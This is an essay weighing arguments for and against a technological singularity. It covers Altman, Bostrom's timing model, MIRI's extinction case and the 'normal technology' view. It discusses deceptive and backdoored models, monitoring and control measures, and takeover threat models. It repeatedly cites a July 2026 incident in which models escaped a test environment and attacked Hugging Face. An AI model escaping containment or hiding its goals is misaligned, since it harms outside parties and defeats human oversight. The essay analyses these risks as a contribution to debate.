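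Altman's case is easier for most people to accept. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay, he argues that the change will come gradually and that people will get used to each step. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he writes. People were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph, and soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but also expects the world to become rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He thinks people will find new things to do, partly because they care about other people and not much about machines. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, he imagines, would think our jobs were just games, and he hopes future jobs will look just as fake to us.

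Altman was even more positive a year later, when *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted him as expecting "incredible, hugely positive" results for the world. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, had already objected to this tone in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thanks Altman for the earlier essay but says it tries to convince readers that all will be fine when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine".

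The essay is more conditional than its tone suggests. Altman proposes that developers first solve the alignment problem, so they can "robustly guarantee" that AI acts on what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His account of adaptation mostly describes life after the first step has succeeded. Gradual change can also end badly, because people can hand over control a little at a time without noticing any sharp break.

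### Does greater intelligence bring better ethics?

Some optimists believe that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also be far more ethical. Yudkowsky was once sure of it. Kurzweil comes close to this view when he writes that evolution moves towards greater intelligence, creativity and love, and so towards what people have traditionally meant by God. If this were true, an AI that intelligent would need little work to align.

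Wood calls the idea "superethics", and Transpolitica's chapter on the singularitarian stance gives four replies to it:

- Clever people are not reliably good, as politics, crime, academia and business all show.
- An AGI might reach ethical conclusions that differ from ours, and might decide that painlessly destroying large numbers of people was the best way to achieve its aims.
- Even if a perfect AGI would protect people, the one that somebody actually builds may have defects. Wood worries about an "immature superintelligence", which is very powerful but still makes errors in situations that nobody predicted.
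- The programming might stop an AGI from acting on its own better judgement. Developers might do this to guard against hackers, or a company in a hurry might disable a safety mechanism that it wrongly considered too strict.

The comparison with clever people is probably the weakest of these replies, because it shows only that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness in humans, while believers in superethics are talking about minds far outside the human range. The reply about different conclusions is open to the objection that if the AGI's ethics were better than ours, we might be the ones who were mistaken. Wood partly answers this in Transpolitica's chapter on the singularity shadow, where he doubts that a single universal set of "super ethics" exists.

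The replies about defects and programming are stronger because they work even if superethics is true. They also show why making AI safe is difficult. An AGI that always follows its instructions will follow terrible ones, while one that overrides them for ethical reasons is safe only if its ethics are good.

Bostrom gave the best-known argument against superethics in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means something like skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A superintelligence in this sense could, without contradiction, want only to count grains of sand or to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand human ethics perfectly and use that knowledge only to predict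 what people will do.

One philosophical objection, which David Chalmers discusses in *The Singularity* (2010), goes back to Immanuel Kant, who thought that being rational requires acting morally. If rationality constrains what a being can value, a being that became much more rational might also become much more moral. Bostrom answers that his thesis is about intelligence, not rationality in this fuller sense. An agent that ignored good moral reasons might be irrational by Kant's standard and still be extremely good at getting what it wants. This seems right, though it means that the thesis is plausible partly because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly.

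Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon attack that definition in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). They argue that the usual case for danger relies on two meanings of "intelligence". An AI that escapes human control needs general intelligence, which would include the ability to think about its own goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue goals that are already fixed. If so, nobody can combine the two claims into one argument. A defender of the usual case can reply that being able to think about a goal is different from having a reason to give it up. Someone can understand a religion's commandments thoroughly without wanting to obey them. A defender can also question whether a machine would need to reflect on its goals to outmanoeuvre people.

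If the orthogonality thesis is true, a superintelligence isn't bound to be good, but it doesn't follow that one is likely to be bad. Developers train present systems on human writing and then correct their behaviour, rather than picking goals at random. We need evidence about this process to judge what goals it will produce, because the thesis is only about which minds are possible.

### What past technologies can show

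Many optimists rely more on history than on philosophy. People have repeatedly feared new technologies and then mostly benefited from them. Altman uses the phrase "if history is any guide" and cites the new kinds of work people found after the industrial revolution. The argument has some force because the historical record is long, many of the technologies were dangerous, and the people who predicted general ruin were wrong each time.

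Things went well partly because people corrected their mistakes. Transpolitica lists cases in which governments did so through regulation. They made cars safer and banned leaded petrol. They restricted the CFC gases in refrigerators and aerosol cans, which kept the ozone hole from growing. They required dairies to pasteurise milk, which had often given children fatal diseases. Wood uses these cases to defend regulation, but they also limit what the optimist can infer from the good record, because technology and correction produced it together. In each case people lived long enough to notice the harm, and the technology could not stop them from acting on it.

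The companies that made CFCs sometimes tried to keep them in use, but governments could overrule them. If a superintelligent AI made the important decisions, or could prevent people from switching it off, people might see the harm clearly and still be unable to do anything about it. Altman accepts that people will make "plenty of mistakes" with superintelligence and that some things will go really wrong, and he expects society to learn from them. That is sensible if alignment has worked and access is widely shared, but it gives no reason to think that alignment will work.

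Humanity's survival so far is also limited evidence that the risks were small, because if an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to consult the record. Beff Jezos and bayeslord offer an evolutionary version of the argument from history, saying that our own intelligence would never have emerged if every species before us had feared its successors. But the successors were the ones that benefited, so the argument offers little comfort to a species that is about to be replaced.

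The events of July 2026 fit the older pattern better than one might expect. During an evaluation, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports the analyst Brian Jackson's view that the models were still working on a task people had given them, that they had not set their own aims or become able to sustain themselves, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. People could therefore learn from the mistake. The incident is good evidence about those models but weaker evidence about later ones that might be able to resist being shut down.

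### Does delay cost lives?

Yudkowsky's worry in 2000 about his grandparents illustrates a serious argument. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, people die every day because it doesn't exist yet. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. To those who say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, he replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to risk an operation and when, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

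The 62 million deaths in a year are about 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion people. For a rough estimate, suppose we count only people now alive, count each life equally, and assume that AI would have prevented all of those deaths. Delaying AI by a year is then worth it only if the delay lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A year of safety research that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would justify the delay, but one that cut it from 2% to 1.5% would not.

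The exact threshold is a little lower, because some people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If m is the share of people who die each year and p is the chance that launching now kills everyone, the delay has to lower that chance by more than m(1 − p)/(1 − m). If p is 50%, this is about 0.4 percentage points.

It may seem that the cost is smaller in practice because cures would take years to reach everyone after AI arrived. This is probably a mistake, since delaying the AI by a year also delays the cures by a year. But the sum leaves out several other things, and they don't all point the same way:

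- Future generations count for nothing in it. If everyone dies, nobody is born afterwards, and anyone who gives those lives much weight will accept a far longer delay for a far smaller reduction in risk.
- AI might not prevent all the deaths, and ordinary medicine might prevent many of them without it. Either would make delay cheaper.
- Other dangers continue while people wait, including war and engineered pandemics, which superintelligence might help to prevent. This makes delay more expensive.
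- Some bad outcomes don't kill everyone, such as a permanent dictatorship.
- A year's delay lowers the risk only if people use the year well.

The acceptable level of risk depends most on whose lives are counted. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Bostrom counts only people now alive and finds much higher risks acceptable. He supposes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below 97%. This result depends on very long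 lives. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the same formula would put the limit at about 33%.

Never launching is a poor alternative to compare with, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research steadily lowers the risk. His formula for the best delay gives these results:

| Risk if launched now | Research removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
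|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

When research is very slow, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and when it is very fast, a short delay is enough. Long delays are best when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace.

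These figures depend heavily on an assumption that favours an early launch. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at 2.5%, to match 40 years of remaining life, but only about 0.75% of people die in a year. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so a constant rate of 2.5% puts too many deaths in the early years. With 0.75% in the same formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from 8 months to about 11 years, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Still, the case for a short wait looks considerably weaker than it does in the table.

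Bostrom adds that people should usually wait longer if they care less about the distant future, or would not stake their present life on a small chance of a vastly longer one. They should usually wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. People who are old, sick or poor have more reason to hurry than people who are young and comfortable. This is a problem for the comparison with surgery, because a patient decides about her own operation, whereas a few developers or governments would decide for everybody at once. Bostrom also says that effective treatments for ageing that didn't need superintelligence could make the best date considerably later, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

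His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to a system capable of AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He thinks safety research will advance fastest once researchers can study such a system. The plan depends on developers being able to pause at that point. A developer with competitors close behind might not be able to, and if the system was already dangerous during testing, there would be no safe time to pause.

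In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tells readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had also planned to analyse the question in terms of humanity's long-term survival, but set this aside as work that "might never get done". In *Superintelligence* (2014) he had treated reducing existential risk as the main moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view. He doesn't retract this in the newer paper, since there he asks what is best for a different group of people.

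### Hope and complacency

Wood says the optimistic form of what he calls outcome determinism comes from a belief in superethics and from a relentlessly positive temperament. People with this temperament notice evidence of human flourishing but discount evidence that people are becoming more alienated and divided, or that angry people are gaining more power. Transpolitica still allows for cautious optimism, provided that people keep assessing the situation realistically, watch for unexpected developments and act when they need to.

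This standard doesn't depend on how fast someone wants to go. Bostrom would accept risks that many people find appalling, but he states them openly and says what would change his mind, so he isn't complacent. Kurzweil describes the dangers and proposes defences, although his hope that AI will absorb good values from society is much vaguer than his plans for biotechnology. Altman is harder to place. He names alignment as the first task, but he doesn't say in his essay how likely developers are to fail at it, or what they should do if the systems are ready before the solution is. This omission is serious because he believes the takeoff has already started.

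Beff Jezos and bayeslord come closest to what Wood means by risk complacency. They dismiss warnings as "fear-mongering" and tell readers not to worry that unconscious machines might replace conscious ones, because evolution will favour consciousness. They give no evidence for this and suggest no way to test it.

Bostrom's last model shows how people might act on an estimate. In the model, nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI-capable system is, and researchers test it each time they cut its risk by another fifth. The best policy is to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and to continue working on it if it keeps failing. He points out that the tests are of little use unless the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision in response to the results.

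## The case for expecting a catastrophic outcome

Yudkowsky, who in 2000 wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, now campaigns to stop anyone from building it. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title literally. He changed his mind about the danger within about three years of founding the institute, and about what governments should do some twenty years after that.

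### From building superintelligence to opposing it

Yudkowsky founded the institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's January 2024 account of its history, the aim was to develop greater-than-human intelligence quickly, on the assumption that it would bring greater-than-human morality. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target for a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person at first but able to redesign itself, though he would have preferred 2005. He wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed, and he thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China.

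The next year he turned to Friendly AI, his name for a benevolent system of this kind. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, ruled out any design that was safe only while the AI had limited intelligence or believed something false, because such a design would fail as the AI improved. He thought success and failure could both have arbitrarily large consequences, a view close to Wood's. But his policy chapter still puts minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (deliberately giving up a technology).

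Yudkowsky later decided that he had hardly changed his mind in 2001, as he describes in Read the Sequences' *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, a 2008 blog essay. Friendly AI was at first a contingency plan in case his old beliefs about morality were mistaken. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, and each time repair the argument for his existing strategy without having to rethink the strategy itself.

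The break came in late 2002, and Yudkowsky attributes it to a science-fiction story he was trying to write about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thought behind it. In Read the Sequences' *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he says he had been contrasting human intelligence with natural selection, and the story's effect gave him a third example, which made him look for what all three had in common. He called it an optimization process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". Such a process doesn't need wisdom, and with a different goal it would steer towards a different future just as effectively. This is much the same idea as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. When Yudkowsky applied this idea to an AI design he had proposed in 1997, he concluded that the design would have wiped out humanity for nothing, by turning everything within reach into generic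 tools such as computers with no programs to run.

He had long accepted that nanotechnology might kill everyone, but had never really believed that the intelligence explosion itself could go wrong. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, from Read the Sequences, he describes realising that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his reasons for taking the risk. Being the most careful project in the race would not help if that project still failed. He thought the only rule that would have saved him was to refuse to proceed until he knew it was safe.

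This reverses the burden of proof in the *Singularitarian Principles*, which required a justification for delay. It doesn't address the other half of Yudkowsky's old argument, that somebody else will build the AI anyway. For the next two decades, his answer was to solve the technical problem first.

MIRI worked on the mathematical foundations of alignment and, from 2017, also on more engineering-heavy approaches. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a mid-2010s interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky said that outcomes are "not good by default" but that people could make them good through hard work. He also doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push of 2017 had "largely failed". On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new MIRI strategy of "death with dignity",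 ostensibly as a joke. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the announcement's opening claim that humanity obviously "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

MIRI then turned to politics in 2023. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to hold back frontier AI for a very long time. ChatGPT had started a public discussion of extinction, and people outside the field responded more sensibly than MIRI had expected. The change of policy came from a new judgement about which of two unlikely plans had the better chance, rather than from a new argument about the danger. MIRI admitted that policy work too seemed "very unlikely to save us". One colleague dissented in the same announcement,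 arguing that the institute could do more through research aimed at regulators, scientific advisers and the AI companies.

Yudkowsky's warnings may also have helped bring about what he feared. Transformer's *Book Review* compares him to a figure from Greek tragedy, because his account of how powerful AI could become proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating".

### The argument of the book

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easy to predict that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. They don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or exactly what it would do. MIRI's *The Problem*, a briefing on the institute's website, covers the same material more briefly.

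The argument starts from how companies make modern AI. Programmers write an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system's outputs score well. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind the method, compares designing this algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. Programmers don't write the resulting network line by line, and they can't read it to find out why it makes a given choice, so they can't look up an AI's goals or type in better ones. A young field of research tries to work out what happens inside these networks, but Neel Nanda, who leads such work at Google DeepMind, has called it "absolutely ridiculous" to infer from its progress that the existential risk won't be an issue.

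MIRI next argues that training rewards behaviour, and that many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Its main example is human evolution. Natural selection in effect optimised people for passing on their genes, but people acquired a set of rough substitutes for that goal, such as a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects an AI to acquire similar substitutes, which match the developers' intentions in training but stop matching them once the AI is intelligent enough to have new options.

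AI researchers call choosing the right goal "outer alignment" and getting a chosen goal into the system "inner alignment". MIRI considers both problems unsolved and the inner one more basic. On this view, the familiar story of a machine that grants a careless wish too literally is too optimistic, because nobody yet knows how to give an AI a chosen goal.

A superintelligence with a goal other than human welfare could kill people without hating them. Yudkowsky told Horgan that the fatal case is an AI that "neither loves you nor hates you" and treats people as material it could use for something else. People would also have nothing to bargain with. Two parties have reason to cooperate when each can gain or lose by what the other does, but a system that could take us apart whether or not we cooperated would have no such reason. People might also try to change its goals or switch it off, which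 would make them an obstacle to almost any goal it had.

The final argument is that developers would get no second attempt. Engineers usually get things working by failing and trying again, which is how developers make today's chatbots behave. But nobody would have tested these methods on a system able to overpower humanity before the first one existed, and if the methods then failed, nobody would be left to improve them. MIRI calls this the "first critical try".

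MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. The briefing cites Hinton in support, but he has called 10% within twenty years a reasonable figure for governments, and in April 2024 he gave his own estimate as more than 50%.

It is hard to reach a probability above 90% with an argument that has several steps. If there are four independent steps, each has to be about 97% likely for the whole argument to reach 90%. Yudkowsky reminded Horgan that each detail added to a story makes it less probable. He would reply that the good outcome is the one that depends on many details, since people must choose a suitable goal, instil it and do both correctly the first time. In Read the Sequences, he complains of would-be AI builders who, when told how small the target for a good outcome is, ask how he can be sure they won't win the lottery.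 The 97% figure also comes from too simple a calculation, because hardly anyone disputes the first step, and AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways. Most of the disagreement is about how small the target is, which depends on what training does to an AI's goals.

### What the critics dispute

Sympathetic reviewers mainly object to the book's certainty. *Book Review*, a post on LessWrong, limits the claim in the book's title to AI built under roughly present conditions with techniques close to current ones. The reviewer would also add "probably" before "dies", but otherwise agrees. Kraus considers the questions underlying the case unsettled. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, is harsher, finding the book "significantly less coherent" than the authors' earlier writing and its premises not fully explained.

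The comparison with evolution is probably the weakest support for the premise about goals. Natural selection had no way to detect what people wanted or to correct them when they invented junk food. Developers can test a system in new situations, see where its behaviour departs from what they intended and retrain it. MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both find the simplest thing that works and build on it. This similarity is a reason to expect some mismatch between the goals people intend and the goals they get, but it gives much less idea of how large the mismatch would be.

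The main evidence against the premise is the behaviour of today's models. Companies train them on human writing and then reward them for helpful and decent answers. The resulting models mostly do what people ask, refuse many harmful requests and answer ethical questions much as their developers would wish. They also seem to grasp what people mean by an instruction. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky discussed a sceptic's story in which an AI, asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, turns the solar system into computing equipment, exterminating humanity in the process. He answered that everyone in the audience knows this would be unfriendly, and that an AI which fully understood such judgements might need no compromises in its design. Today's models appear to have much of this understanding.

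MIRI replies that an AI can understand human values and pass an ethics test without holding those values, and can be docile when that is convenient. MIRI compares relying on such evidence to deciding whether to trust someone with real power by watching them play a board game while they know you are watching. Its examples of hidden misbehaviour include Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, in which a model trained with secret instructions hid them during evaluation and tried, incompetently, to work out when to lie. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1-preview.

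The Anthropic experiment is weaker evidence than it may sound. The researchers planted the secret instructions, so it shows that a model can conceal a goal but not that ordinary training produces goals worth concealing. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is more worrying in one respect, because nobody intended it. But according to Jackson, the models were still pursuing the task people had set them. This fits MIRI's claim that capable systems pursue objectives relentlessly, past obstacles their developers meant to keep in place, better than it fits the claim that training leaves them with unrelated objectives.

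The board-game comparison is also mistaken if it means that good behaviour tells us nothing. If bad behaviour in a test is evidence of bad goals, good behaviour must be some evidence against them. The strength of that evidence depends on how well a badly aligned model could fake good behaviour. Suppose someone is 90% sure a model's goals are wrong, and a well-aligned model would pass a test 99% of the time. A pass lowers their confidence only to about 89% if a model with wrong goals would pass 90% of the time, but to about 73% if it would pass 30% of the time. MIRI describes the first models to attempt deception as relatively bad at it, which suggests that present systems are nearer to the second case.

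However, a substitute goal need not involve deception, just as someone with a sweet tooth isn't pretending to care about nutrition. A model could behave well today without deceiving anyone, and its goals could still diverge from ours when it became far more capable. This seems to be the strongest version of the premise, and tests on weaker systems can't refute it. Yudkowsky acknowledged to Horgan that in one conceivable world, the tricks engineers develop for controlling weaker AIs "carry over pretty well" to superhuman ones and MIRI's work was never necessary, but he considers that world improbable. The behaviour of current models doesn't show that we live in that world, but it should make that possibility somewhat more probable than it was when he said so.

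Some critics point to Yudkowsky's record. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody in the early or mid-2000s could reasonably have been very confident of a fast take-off, because its advocates had not yet addressed many possible arguments for a slow one. This is a good reason not to take his probabilities on trust, but it doesn't show where the present argument fails. When Horgan called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, Yudkowsky answered that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalysing the people who worry about them. If someone worries about goblins in the closet, he argued, the rational thing is to open the door and look.

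People who take the danger seriously also disagree about tactics. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists", who think a moderate tone keeps them on good terms with industry, universities and government. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and might act if somebody stated the case bluntly. Both sides sincerely believe what they say, and also think their own approach is better publicity.

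### Whether this is outcome determinism

The actual claim is conditional, although the book's title sounds like the pessimistic form of Wood's outcome determinism and the "death with dignity" post came close to it. MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspend frontier research, and it was trying to persuade them to do so, which a fatalist would have no reason to attempt. The authors are also very pessimistic about the chances of such an agreement, but they don't think a rescue is impossible.

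Yudkowsky and Soares don't think superintelligence is bad in itself. MIRI would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed it. They would prefer people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading minds, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. This would also be a singularity in Vinge's sense, since he counted enhanced humans among the routes to it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore oppose one kind of singularity and hope for another, which an outcome determinist could not consistently do.

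Wood also expects carelessness to end badly, but his recommendations assume that careful design could make the outcome good. Yudkowsky and Soares think that listing desirable characteristics is of little use if developers can't reliably train a system to have them. MIRI, where they are the two best-known figures, wants all AI development to stop until somebody has solved alignment, and the two of them don't think humanity should even attempt the technical work at its present level of ability. Wood's programme is reasonable if inner alignment turns out to be an ordinary engineering problem, and theirs would then give up a great deal unnecessarily. But if the problem is as hard as they say, even developers who followed Wood's principles carefully would cause a catastrophe.

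Their own alternative, uploading human minds, has problems too. Readers of MIRI's 2024 announcement objected that uploading is probably many decades away. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate for AGI was nine years. One reader also doubted that uploading would be safe, because even the nicest human, running at superhuman speed for what felt like millions of years, might accidentally destroy everyone else. Another replied that a mind so capable should also be far better at avoiding such mistakes.

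## The case against expecting a singularity

Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Wood disagree about how a singularity would turn out, but all three think one could come within decades. Many people doubt this, for independent reasons. Some expect AI to keep improving quickly but think it will change the world no faster than electricity did. Others think today's methods can't produce general intelligence, or that the singularity is a religious idea in technical language.

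### AI as an ordinary technology

The best-known version of the first view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important. Their median expectation is that AI's economic effects will take decades.

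Their argument about speed depends on the distance between what an AI can do and what anybody uses it for. They divide the path into four stages:

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as language models | Cost, hardware, and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | Costly errors, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
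| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | The time it takes to learn new habits |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and firms, laws and norms adjust | Reorganization, regulation, and the need for many parties to act together |

Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factories gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised people.

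Narayanan and Kapoor find similar delays with AI. They looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that errors in complex models are hard to catch. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but then missed two thirds of cases. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe, whereas the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours.

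None of this requires AI research to stall. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, were puzzled that people began to agree with them after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5, since neither one weak release nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence about whether their view is right. They suggest looking at how people use AI instead. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on a given day.

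One objection is that AI, unlike electricity, can help with its own adoption by writing software and redesigning a firm's procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the worst delays come from regulation and from institutions that can't coordinate. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although its drawbacks are obvious. That is a good answer for airports, hospitals and courts, but a weaker one for AI research, because an AI company that uses its own models to build better ones doesn't need to persuade a cautious customer or wait for a regulator.

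Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about danger. They think that people should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that talk of intelligence confuses the matter. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which it could be more intelligent than people who have its help.

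Yudkowsky and Soares assume that nobody could stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so the outcome depends entirely on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent capable systems from gaining power. Engineers already have many ways to do this, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, monitoring it, and having it stop automatically when it crosses a safety limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such supervision to make up a growing share of human work.

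The comparison between AI and people with AI assumes that the AI helps honestly, which people who fear misalignment doubt. Its proponents also admit that a human who plays chess alongside a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. If much other work became like chess, people might keep formal control while contributing nothing to the decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few real tasks are like chess. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion will be hard to test. They don't think it means much if an AI talks someone into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. By that standard, an AI that raised far more money than professional fundraisers wouldn't refute the prediction, and an experiment that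 could refute it might have to harm its subjects.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. The essay also argues that people are unlikely to give power to a machine that takes orders too literally, because a robot that stole paperclips when asked to get them quickly, for example, would fail its first trials and be redesigned.

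This answers the worry about a machine that takes instructions too literally, but not MIRI's fear of a system that passes every test and still has the wrong goals. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AIs to catch it lying. They may be right, but MIRI thinks nobody knows how to do this reliably. The claim that controlling AI requires no breakthroughs therefore looks much less secure than the claim that adoption is slow.

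The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is also hard to reconcile with their view that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, because those models attacked an outside company during an evaluation. The incident supports their practical advice, since such a test calls for tighter limits on access and better monitoring. It counts more against their confidence that developers will take that advice in time.

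Kapoor and Narayanan have since clarified the limits of their case. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson treated whether AI is normal as the question underlying all the others. He accepted their account of the labour market but thought that the dangers of AI justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares. They said it had never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt anything.

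The same should be true of an AI that pursued its own goals. It wouldn't have to wait for hospitals to change their procedures, so slow diffusion is much less reassuring about loss of control than about jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI able to improve itself would become superintelligent, since a better technical design wouldn't remove obstacles outside the system. The philosopher David Thorstad also doubts that self-improvement would run away, because improvements become harder to find. But *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless and until there is a discontinuity, though he wasn't very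 worried about self-improvement. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list among their most important essays one from August 2026 whose title states that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The "yet" seems right, and it leaves open the possibility that AI will later do such research, which is the case singularitarians care about most.

They also don't claim that progress will stop. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but couldn't have predicted electricity. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "normal" is the wrong word because they seem to expect something very like AGI within a few decades, able to replace people in much of what people do. If this reading is correct, they disagree with Wood more about how hard the machines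 will be to control than about what the machines will be able to do.

### Doubts about present methods

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus doubt the technology itself. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. They learn by predicting text, and text leaves out most of what people and animals learn from living in the physical world. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours because she already understands how objects move. He made the same point in his answer to Musk about self-driving cars. LeCun wants to build systems that use video and other sensory data to learn how the world changes, predict what their actions would do, and plan accordingly.

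He has also given a mathematical reason for doubting language models. They write one small piece of text at a time, and each piece may be a mistake that takes the answer off course for good. If each piece has a chance e of being such a mistake, an answer of n pieces has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of staying on course. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% after 1,000 pieces and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

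The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never goes back to correct one. Models can now check their work, run their code and try again. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't tend to exaggerate, accept that this matters. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan published a critique, written with three colleagues, in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that Google hadn't released the code, and that the agents might have copied existing systems. But they still counted the experiment as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. That should be almost impossible if errors build up as the formula implies.

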